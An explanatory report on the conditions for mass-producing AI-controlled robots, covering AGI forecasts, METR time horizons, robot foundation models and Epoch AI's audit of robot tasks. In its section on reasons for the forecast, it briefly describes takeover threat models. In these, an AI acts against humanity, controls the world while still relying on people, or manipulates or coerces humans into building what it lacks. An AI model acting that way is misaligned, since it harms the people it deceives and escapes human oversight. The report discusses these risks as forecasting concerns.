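# Preconditions for mass-produced autonomous robots controlled by advanced AI

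## The outcome being forecast and the conditions it depends on

An autonomous robot senses, decides and acts physically without a person controlling it, on site or remotely. Engineers have built such robots for narrow jobs, such as vacuuming floors and driving taxis, but nobody yet makes one that can do physical work in general. Progress in AI has raised the possibility that factories will one day make millions or billions of general-purpose robots controlled by AI. Researchers disagree by decades about when this might happen, partly because they are often forecasting different events.

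The robots could have any shape. Much of the evidence concerns humanoids, because most of the world's equipment suits human bodies. Humanoids are roughly human-shaped and usually have two arms and two legs. But many of the robots that do the work may look more like cranes, carts or arms on a bench.

### The parts of a robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles things or positions them. Its body consists of rigid links connected by joints. Actuators, typically electric motors with gearing, move the joints. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a precision gear called a reducer, placed between the motor and the joint, lowers the speed and increases the force. A humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale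 Up?*, a report by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI.

Some of a robot's sensors measure the robot itself, such as the angle of each joint, and others, such as cameras, distance sensors and touch sensors, measure its surroundings. An onboard computer reads the sensors and commands the motors. It may run either instructions that a programmer wrote or a robot foundation model, a neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on many tasks. Such a model typically takes in camera images, joint angles and an instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and outputs the next small movement. The motors carry it out, the sensors measure the result, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

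Much of the training data comes from teleoperation, the control of a robot by a person at a distance. ISO's vocabulary classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device", not a robot. Companies also use teleoperation to get work done, which makes video a poor guide to autonomy, because a robot folding shirts under remote control can look like one folding them on its own. A better sign of autonomy is transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training.

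A traditional factory arm is not autonomous. A technician guides it through a series of positions, or types them in, and the controller replays them. If a car door arrives five centimetres out of place, the arm still welds at the programmed position and misses the door. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that industrial arms have surpassed human arms in precision and force for over half a century. But because they could not see or think, engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great expense. An autonomous machine would locate the door, work out a new path and detect a failed weld.

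Many cases fall in between, such as an arm whose camera lets it correct for a crooked door but for nothing else. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform "intended tasks" from sensing and without human intervention, but doesn't specify how hard those tasks must be. That is fine for a standard vocabulary but too loose for a forecast, because some of the 5 million industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics counts in factories could already meet the definition.

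### Four different outcomes

Manufacturers have already sold millions of robots, if any kind of robot counts. Denain and Rivière estimate that they made 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones, but only about 16,000 humanoids. Humanoid sales are rising fast, but they are weak evidence that the robots do useful work. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market-research firm, counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the recording of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The year's total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, and most of the latest growth came from robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

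Robots that do most physical jobs are a far more demanding outcome. The forecast could be that such robots exist or that they are doing the jobs, which would take far more of them. Billions of people do physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on automated production, supposes in one calculation that a robot working day and night at a good pace could replace six people. Even at that rate, taking over most of the work would require well over a hundred million machines. "Most" is also ambiguous, because a robot that can do 95% of a warehouse job may still leave the employer needing a person on site for the rest.

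None of that requires factories that build robots without human labour. Forethought describes such production as a set of factories that together copy themselves, with machines making parts for other machines, rather than a single robot copying itself. How much of the supply chain the forecast includes matters a lot, because an assembly plant could run without workers and still depend on reducers that people made from metal that people mined.

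The newsletter Planned Obsolescence, edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, offers a useful test of how automated a sector is, based on how much it would still produce without any humans. Suppose a robot industry makes 1,000 machines a month. Without people it would make none today, and Cotra argues that the same is true of every major sector of the economy. If it could make ten a month without people, its AI would have reached what Cotra calls adequacy. The AI would reach parity when removing it would reduce output more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would raise output above 1,000. "Fully automated" could mean any of these stages, and they might be years apart.

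Self-sufficient AI means AI and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed it as a more concrete milestone than the usual ones. If every person suddenly died, the AI systems would go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. Besides running robot factories, machines would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, put up buildings, and keep power stations running. AI that could run a power station through robots is not self-sufficient while people still do the job.

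The more advanced of these outcomes don't always include the less advanced ones. AI could become self-sufficient while people still held many physical jobs, because an economy that exists only to expand its own production doesn't need robot babysitters or waiters. Cotra also allows for a route through microscopic machines, with few robots of the familiar kind.

Someone can consistently expect mass sales of robots soon and self-sufficiency much later. *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, forecasts that humanoid shipments will grow by nearly 95% a year and pass 510,000 a year by 2030, for a total of about a million machines from 2025. A slightly more optimistic reader could expect two million robots carrying crates, with people still repairing them and mining the ore to build more. That reader could also agree with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who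 put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10% in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years.

### Reasons for making the forecast

One reason is economic growth. Binder argues that physical production has always been held back because nobody can manufacture workers, however cheap machines become. Capable robots would remove that limit, since an economy could use its output to build more workers. An "industrial explosion" is the accelerating growth of physical production that could follow once automated factories can build more automated factories.

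The same factories could make weapons. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival, and would need few soldiers or defence workers to use that advantage. For military purposes, the important date is when factories can run without human labour, regardless of progress in household robots.

Self-sufficiency matters most to people who worry about AI acting against humanity. Planned Obsolescence explains that AI that killed everyone before machines could replace human labour would destroy its own means of survival. But AI takeover could come before self-sufficiency, because AI could control the world while still relying on people for physical work, or could manipulate or coerce some of them into building what it lacked.

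### The chain of conditions

For AI-controlled robots to spread through the economy and then build their own successors, six conditions have to hold:

1. Capable AI must exist, able to plan physical work and cope with surprises about as well as a person, at a competitive cost.
2. That AI must be able to control a body, turning its plans into reliable movement in unfamiliar places with no teleoperator behind it.
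3. The hardware must be durable and affordable enough for a robot to earn more than it costs to buy, run and repair.
4. Factories and parts must be available in sufficient numbers, from assembly plants down to reducers and motors.
5. Machines must remove human labour from production, including the mining, maintenance and odd jobs that people still do around automated equipment.
6. Governments must give permission, and customers must adopt the robots and rearrange their work around them.

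Many authors call the AI in the first condition artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Binder uses the term for AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. OpenAI's definition is stricter, requiring systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra finds the term so vague that she tries to avoid it. Because definitions differ, two people can give different dates for AGI while expecting much the same future.

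Simple robots can sell in large numbers with very few of these conditions met, as robot vacuum cleaners have. The fifth condition is necessary for unstaffed factories and self-sufficient AI, but not for robots to do most physical jobs.

The conditions are listed in logical order, but they need not be met in that order. Companies can improve motors, build factories and expand the supply of parts while the AI is still inadequate, and regulators can run trials early. If nobody prepares in advance, the delays add up. Denain and Rivière find that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so robots would be in short supply after a breakthrough in AI. Removing human labour can start early too, one task at a time, but it can't finish until robots can handle repairs and other irregular work.

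Meeting some of these conditions also helps to meet earlier ones. Working robots generate data for training better control systems. Unit cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, a pattern economists call an experience curve. If it falls by 20% per doubling, a robot that costs $50,000 when the industry has made 10,000 costs $40,000 at 20,000 and $32,000 at 40,000. Lower prices attract more customers, which increases production further. Robots can help to build factories and parts, and a larger industry can supply AI developers with more chips and electricity. AI could raise output even before robots work well, by directing human workers through cameras and earpieces.

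These loops start out weak. Denain and Rivière largely leave robots building robots out of their estimates because they expect it to matter only once many capable robots are already in use. The loops can also work in reverse. A serious accident could lead regulators to restrict robots, which would cut off the data that might have made them safer.

### Conditional probability and doubling time

Because the conditions affect one another, a forecaster can't estimate each in isolation and multiply the results. The right tool is conditional probability, the probability of one event given that certain others have happened. For two events A and B,

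$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A).$$

If capable AI would help engineers design better robots, multiplying the overall probabilities of capable AI and durable hardware underestimates the chance of getting both. In an invented example, capable AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035, and durable hardware has a 50% chance by then with the AI but only 10% without it. The chance of getting both is 50% of 50%, or 25%. Using the hardware's average chance across both cases, 30%, would give only 15%. Cotra also conditions on capable AI in the debate with Lee, who had allowed that AI might be clever enough within ten years but lack bodies to operate. She replies that if AI is good enough to run today's humanoids, it may have many bodies available, since companies already make thousands a year and production is growing.

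Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to a million requires about six doublings, which would take three years if production doubled every six months and twelve years if it doubled every two years. Going from a million to a billion requires another ten doublings. A forecast of "millions or billions" therefore covers a wide range of dates, even for someone who is sure of the growth rate.

The doubling time also depends on what is counted. If a factory makes 100 robots every year, its annual production never doubles, but the total it has made doubles from 100 to 200 in the second year and reaches 400 after the fourth. The difference is smaller in real figures. IFR reports that the number of industrial robots in operation grew by 9% in 2025, a pace that doubles the stock in about eight years, while annual installations grew by 11%, a pace that doubles them in under seven.

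The doubling times that come up most often in this debate are for three different things. Denain and Rivière's figure of six months is how long annual production of humanoids has recently taken to double. Forethought suggests that the stock of self-replicating robots might at first double in about a year. Binder's figure, also roughly a year, is for the total physical output of a fully automated economy.

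## Judging when AI will be advanced enough

How advanced the AI has to be depends on the outcome. To pack boxes in a warehouse, a robot needs a model that can recognise the boxes, move the arm and recover when a box slips, but the model doesn't need to be able to draft contracts. An AI that runs a whole factory has to work for months on end, ordering parts, scheduling work, tracing faults and coping when a supplier goes bankrupt. Self-sufficient AI would need the skills of every industry in the supply chain, including many skills that workers have never written down.

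Published forecasts rarely cover these outcomes. Most estimate when AGI, or AI that can take over AI research, will arrive, which is a different question from when a robot will be able to pack boxes.

AGI does not exist yet. Binder tried and failed to automate a researcher's job with current AI, and likens watching the AI model Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

### METR's time horizons

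The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. One way to write such a curve is

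$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. These hours measure how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster.

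The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error matters little for forecasting, because at 3.6 months per doubling it moves a date by just over four months. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself, but this has not been tested.

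The choice of threshold matters far more. The trend would reach a horizon of one working month, about 170 hours, in roughly ten months, and a horizon of a 40-year career in about three and a half years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project, write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what horizon would let AI replace software engineers, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

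### What software tasks leave out

Even a very long horizon on these tasks would be weak evidence that AI could control robots. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. A robot that breaks a glass also can't undo the mistake the way a programmer can fix and rerun a failed program. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) noted that leading systems still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long workflows, all of which robots need to do.

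A 50% success rate is also too low for most physical work. If *k* is 1 in the formula above, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours and 99% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Even at 99%, a robot that did 500 short tasks in a shift would fail about five times. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.

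In ordinary office work, there is already a gap between AI's projected and reported performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about a year and a half, the time needed for five doublings, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

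Epoch AI tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would mark a person's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard for an employee.

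METR's November update also covers work that requires judgement. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Planning a factory is probably closer to work like this than to fixing a bug, because a plan's flaws can take months to show.

### When AGI might arrive

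Several forecasters nonetheless moved their dates earlier in November 2026, largely because AI has begun speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

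Based on that estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Until this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

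The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also shortened his forecast. Earlier in the year, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. He starts from mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours but showed little sign that it could ask deep questions of its own. Patel thinks AI research needs that ability even less, because companies mainly want whatever makes training work better, and AI can find it by searching persistently through well-defined problems.

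Patel's claim is about where AI is heading. In a follow-up eleven days later, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

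Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%.

The main disagreement is about whether better AI can keep improving AI software when the supply of chips and real-world data is roughly fixed. If doubling research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each improvement comes faster than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows again after an initial jump. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Because that range includes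 values above and below 1, the estimate can't settle the dispute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 50%.

A forecast that AI research will be automated by 2027 is compatible with a forecast of full automation by 2040, because full automation requires AI to be deployed as well as capable, and usually includes physical jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median dates for machines that outperform people at every task and for full automation of labour were 69 years apart. But differing definitions can't explain why Erdil and Kokotajlo give such different odds for the same event.

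Some forecasting questions include a robotics test in their definition of AGI. Estimates for such questions on the forecasting site Metaculus have also fallen, from about 50 years away to about five, according to Sarma and colleagues. Adding a long delay for robotics to one of those dates would count the same delay twice.

### Whether AGI could operate a robot

If a forecast date for advanced AI includes no robotics test, its relevance to robots depends on how well cognitive ability carries over to physical control. Binder claims that an AI able to do every remote job would already have the skills to operate a robot. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and Binder argues that mastering all of them would take spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and continual learning.

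Binder also argues that adequate robot bodies have existed for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

A reader commenting on Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues more simply that people can learn to pilot an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, so a vastly more capable AI should be able to as well. Piloting a robot from a distance is itself a remote job, so Binder's claim is true almost by definition.

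The difficulty then lies in the word "every". A superhuman AI researcher would not need to be able to pilot robots, and an AI could take over nearly all office work while still reacting too slowly to catch a falling cup. A forecaster therefore can't assume that Binder's conclusion will hold by the date predicted for either milestone.

The historical examples are also weaker than they look. Binder observes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. This is partly because the employer still had to pay an operator. But few companies cut that cost by hiring operators in low-wage countries to run machines in high-wage ones, which suggests that the machines were also not good or cheap enough for ordinary work. Someone wearing a split hook also gets feedback from the pull of the cable, which a robot without force sensors lacks.

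Inference Magazine argues that progress in robotics depends on more than intelligence. Language models learned from an enormous supply of text, and robots have nothing comparable. Trial and error is also riskier for a robot than for a model solving maths problems, because a robot can break things. AI could design better training methods and simulators for robots, but someone would still have to test them on real machines, whereas developers can test an automated AI researcher entirely inside a computer.

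The magazine also points to limits that better control would not remove. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands it describes have 17 and 94 sensors. Researchers are working on electronic skins and artificial muscles, and AI could suggest designs, but simulation is a poor substitute for testing whether a sensor survives a month of heavy use.

These objections are strongest against the prediction they address, that robots will do 100% of human tasks soon after an intelligence explosion. Inference Magazine accepts that better control of existing hardware would make some economically useful tasks possible. Binder is interested in industrial work, where engineers could mount tools directly on a robot's arm so that the robot would not need dexterous fingers.

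The shortage of robot data is a more serious problem for Binder. It would matter much less if AGI could learn to use a new machine as quickly as a person does. Binder's AGI can, because it must be capable of continual learning. But an AI that reached expert level in office work through huge amounts of practice on checkable tasks might not have that skill, and would then face the same data shortage as today's models.

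Even if Binder is right, AI will probably automate research on AI software well before it automates factories. Software research happens entirely on computers. Davidson and colleagues add that AI companies can generate the necessary training data themselves, have direct access to their own workflows, and have more incentive to automate because the results come quickly. Chip design comes later, partly because specialists at other companies pass their knowledge from master to apprentice. Chip production comes last because it also involves a wide range of physical tasks.

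As Forethought points out, AI needs only cognitive advances to direct human workers, so a factory might have an AI manager years before it has robot workers.

### One date or two

A forecaster can take a date for AGI and add a lag, or estimate separately when robots will be good enough without AGI.

Adding a lag suits outcomes that need general intelligence anyway, such as self-sufficient AI. A collection of specialised models is unlikely to keep mines, chip plants and power stations running through every emergency. The lag should cover only the time it takes to adapt the AI to robot bodies. Hardware and factory construction are separate conditions, so including them in the lag would count them twice.

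The lag should also depend on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, robotics companies will have had little time to collect data and improve their machines, and the lag could be several years. If it arrives in 2045, there may be no lag, because specialised models may already control robots well.

It is better to set a separate date for robots that do particular jobs. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Using Erdil's 2040 median for all robots would put laundry-folding robots more than a decade later than Erdil expects.

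Robots that do most physical jobs could come about either way, so the forecaster needs the probability that at least one route succeeds. Let G be the event that AGI has arrived and the lag has passed by a given year, and N the event that specialised robotics has succeeded without AGI. Then

$$P(\text{robots good enough}) = P(G) + P(\text{not } G) \times P(N \text{ given not } G).$$

In an invented example for 2035, G has a 40% chance, and N has a 30% chance if G fails. The total is 40% plus 30% of 60%, or 58%. The 30% has to be a conditional probability because, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035, progress in both AI and robotics has probably been disappointing. A forecaster who ignored this and used 50% for N would get a total of 70%.

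## Testing whether AI can control a robot without help

AI meets the second condition for a job when a robot can do it in an unfamiliar place, with nobody steering, and fails so rarely that no one has to stand by. The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. A laundry can tolerate one badly folded towel in a hundred, but a waiter who dropped glasses that often would break several a night.

### From camera image to movement

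Many robots that handle varied objects run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a common type of robot foundation model. A VLA turns an instruction, camera images and joint angles into movement without a separate planning stage. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (Gaba, Rana and colleagues, 2026) reports that older robots often sensed, planned and acted in strict sequence, which made them slow to react.

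The model outputs a short sequence of target positions for the joints, often covering about a second of movement. Some models produce the sequence by diffusion, the technique behind many AI image generators. They start with random movements and refine them over several rounds until they form, say, a smooth reach towards a cup. Conventional control software turns the targets into motor commands and corrects for disturbances. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence before the model predicts the next one.

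Longer sequences make the motion smoother and give a large, slow network time to compute. But the robot makes less use of new sensor data while it carries one out. If someone moves the cup, the hand may close on air before the model can respond.

A model that predicts the next second of movement can easily lose track of a job that takes half an hour, so some developers add a planner. Google DeepMind (2025) paired its VLA with a second model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which breaks a job into steps and passes each one to the VLA as an ordinary sentence. The planner also estimates whether the robot is making progress and can search the web for facts such as local recycling rules.

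### How the model learns

Training usually starts with a large amount of general data. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an audit of robot abilities for Epoch AI, describes several approaches. Google DeepMind and the start-ups Figure and Physical Intelligence build on models already trained on images and text, so the robot can recognise a cup before it has touched one. 1X starts from a video generator, which has learned how scenes change over time. Skild AI uses simulations of many robot bodies, and Generalist AI uses recordings of real physical work.

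This pretraining seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model with models it had trained for one task each, testing them in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. After some extra training on each task, the pretrained model did at least as well as the single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

The model then learns to imitate people. An operator remotely guides a robot through a task hundreds of times, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the operator's movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, the designer of the Robot Olympics, a set of challenges, says he had expected robots to need force sensors to insert a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, by recording more demonstrations.

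A robot trained only to imitate its operator also copies the operator's hesitations and mistakes. Reinforcement learning can reduce these. The robot attempts the task itself, a person or program scores the result, and training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. ByteDance's GR-RL, which uses this method, threads shoelaces through eyelets in 83% of attempts, though about five times slower than a person.

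For difficult tasks, developers still fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data from that task. Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data for most of its Robot Olympics tasks, and its robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average. More demonstrations don't always solve the problem. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a neatly placed shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. For a messier arrangement, it used 3,000 demonstrations, and the success rate was only 40%.

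### Why physical data are scarce

Almost nobody had recorded the forces and joint movements involved in washing up, so robotics companies have to pay for that data by the hour. Much of it is also specific to one machine, because a recording of a two-fingered gripper is little help in controlling a five-fingered hand. Simulators produce data cheaply but get friction and contact slightly wrong, and a robot that has learned to exploit those errors will fail on a real table.

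Generalist AI reportedly has the largest collection of recorded manual work, with 500,000 hours, according to *Robots* (2026), a report by the investment firm Activant Capital. That is about 250 years of full-time work. The company gives people cheap wearable recording devices and adds 10,000 hours a week, which would double the collection in about a year.

How much this will help depends on whether robots follow a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training data and the model's error. One common form is

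$$E = aD^{-b}$$

where *E* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. In November 2025, Generalist AI reported that its GEN-0 model, trained on 270,000 hours of data, improved predictably with more data and computing power, once the network had more than 7 billion adjustable numbers. Its successor, GEN-1, averaged 99% success across several dexterous tasks in April 2026, up from GEN-0's 64%.

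That is the best evidence so far that the approach that worked for language will work for robots, but it comes from a company reporting on tasks it chose. Progress can also be slow even if a scaling law holds. Halving the error would take ten times as much data if *b* were 0.3, but about a thousand times as much, or 500 million hours from today's starting point, if *b* were 0.1. The error in such a law is usually the gap between predicted and recorded movements, which is only loosely related to how often a robot finishes a job.

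Working robots could in theory end the shortage quickly, since ten thousand of them working ten hours a day would record 500,000 hours in five days. However, variety matters more than hours. Activant Capital credits Simbe's robots with five million hours of autonomous operation, but they spend that time rolling past shop shelves, which won't teach a robot to pick up a cup.

### Epoch AI's audit of 14 tasks

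In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded robots on 14 industrial, household and navigation tasks. They based each task's grade on the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and excluded robots that followed a script or were remotely operated.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
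| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have most of the abilities, with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the work in limited places | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
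| Production deployment | Robots do the work commercially and have proved their value | Picking varied items in a warehouse; underwater inspection |

Robots were doing only four of the 14 tasks outside the lab. Three of those mainly involve moving from place to place, and the fourth is warehouse picking. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed. In interviews, roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. Rivière and Denain inferred similar reliability for underwater vehicles from the fact that customers keep using them.

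Success rates varied widely among the lab tasks. Figure's humanoid sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, but took about four times as long as a worker. Physical Intelligence's robots folded T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time, but jeans only 75%. A robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, at about 60% of human speed. Dyna's robots have also folded over 200,000 towels for paying customers. The audit still left laundry in the "validated" grade because no company was selling a robot that could fold the full range of ordinary clothes.

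At the bottom of the scale, the closest thing to a furniture assembler was a Berkeley robot that held planks in place while a person drove all the screws. The final plank had special handles to make it easier to grip. For cooking, robots had fried meat and made a peanut butter sandwich, but none had made pasta or a salad. The grades aren't strictly comparable, because the cooking task also required a robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and the warehouse task had no requirement that difficult.

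Rivière and Denain consider slowness a lesser problem than unreliability, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Their argument is convincing at the faster end of their range. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of human speed does almost seven hours of human work, close to a full shift. At a tenth of human speed it does only two hours' worth, which few employers would pay much for, although a household might not mind if the laundry took all day.

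### Why navigation came first

Moving around requires less precision than handling objects. A delivery robot can cross a pavement ten centimetres off course and still arrive, but a robot hand that is ten centimetres off will miss the glass it is reaching for. Moving around also involves little deliberate contact, so the robot doesn't have to control how hard it presses or notice that something is slipping. With less contact to model, simulators are more accurate for movement than for handling objects, so developers can do more of the training on a computer.

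Warehouse picking succeeded early because companies could make warehouses easier for robots to work in, which nobody can do for every home. Vulcan, for example, works in an area without people, takes items from standard storage pods, and asks for help when it can't handle something.

Driving is an easier problem than manipulation, yet Activant Capital notes that Waymo needed more than a decade to turn its self-driving cars into a working service, and that its competitor Cruise ran up over $10 billion in operating losses. A forecaster who expects manipulation to go from a good demonstration to wide use in two or three years needs to explain why it would be faster than driving. One possible reason is that a household robot's mistakes are usually less dangerous than a car's, so companies can release it earlier.

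### Transfer as the main obstacle

Most demonstrations show a robot doing a task that its developers trained it for, in the place where they trained it. A robot that can't apply its training to other tasks or places competes with conventional automation, which is usually faster and more reliable at a single fixed task.

Suppose a household robot needs 200 skills and each takes nine hours of demonstrations. Without transfer, recording them all would take 1,800 hours, about a year of full-time work. A company could do that once for a product that works in every home, but not for every customer.

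Physical Intelligence had the best evidence of transfer in the audit. Its π0.5 model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms in unfamiliar homes almost as well as a version trained in those homes. π0.5 often needed more than one try. A later model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items of clothing in a new home.

A new room may be one of the easier kinds of novelty for a robot to handle. Nobody had tested whether a robot that can load an empty dishwasher can also load a nearly full one, or whether it can scrub off dried food as well as fresh. Whether robots can clean a kitchen therefore depends heavily on which kitchens the tester includes. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a figure for housework from Stanford's AI Index that is far worse than most of the figures in the audit.

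### Results from late 2026

Google DeepMind has since released two generations of its robot models. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid running the July version picked things up from a table in 68% of attempts and from the floor in 46%. It could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36%, probably because that requires lining up the thread.

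The company tested the November version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on more than 200 real-world tasks. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% depending on the type of task, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. These are relative gains, so a 100% rise means the success rate doubled, for example from 40% to 80%. Some tasks improved far more, with success rising from 0 to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from 0 to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, as the technology outlet 智东西 reported in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

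Google DeepMind also tried the model on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, with 96% success. 凤凰网 points out that the company did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or the speed of the line. If the 96% is per bracket, the robot would fill a ten-bracket container correctly only 66% of the time. If it is per ten-bracket container, each bracket went in correctly about 99.6% of the time. The trial is better evidence than a laboratory test because it took place in real factories, but it covered one simple task in a setting with few surprises.

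General-purpose language models improved even faster. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which the models controlled a simulated humanoid by writing and running code. Each model got five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes over ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

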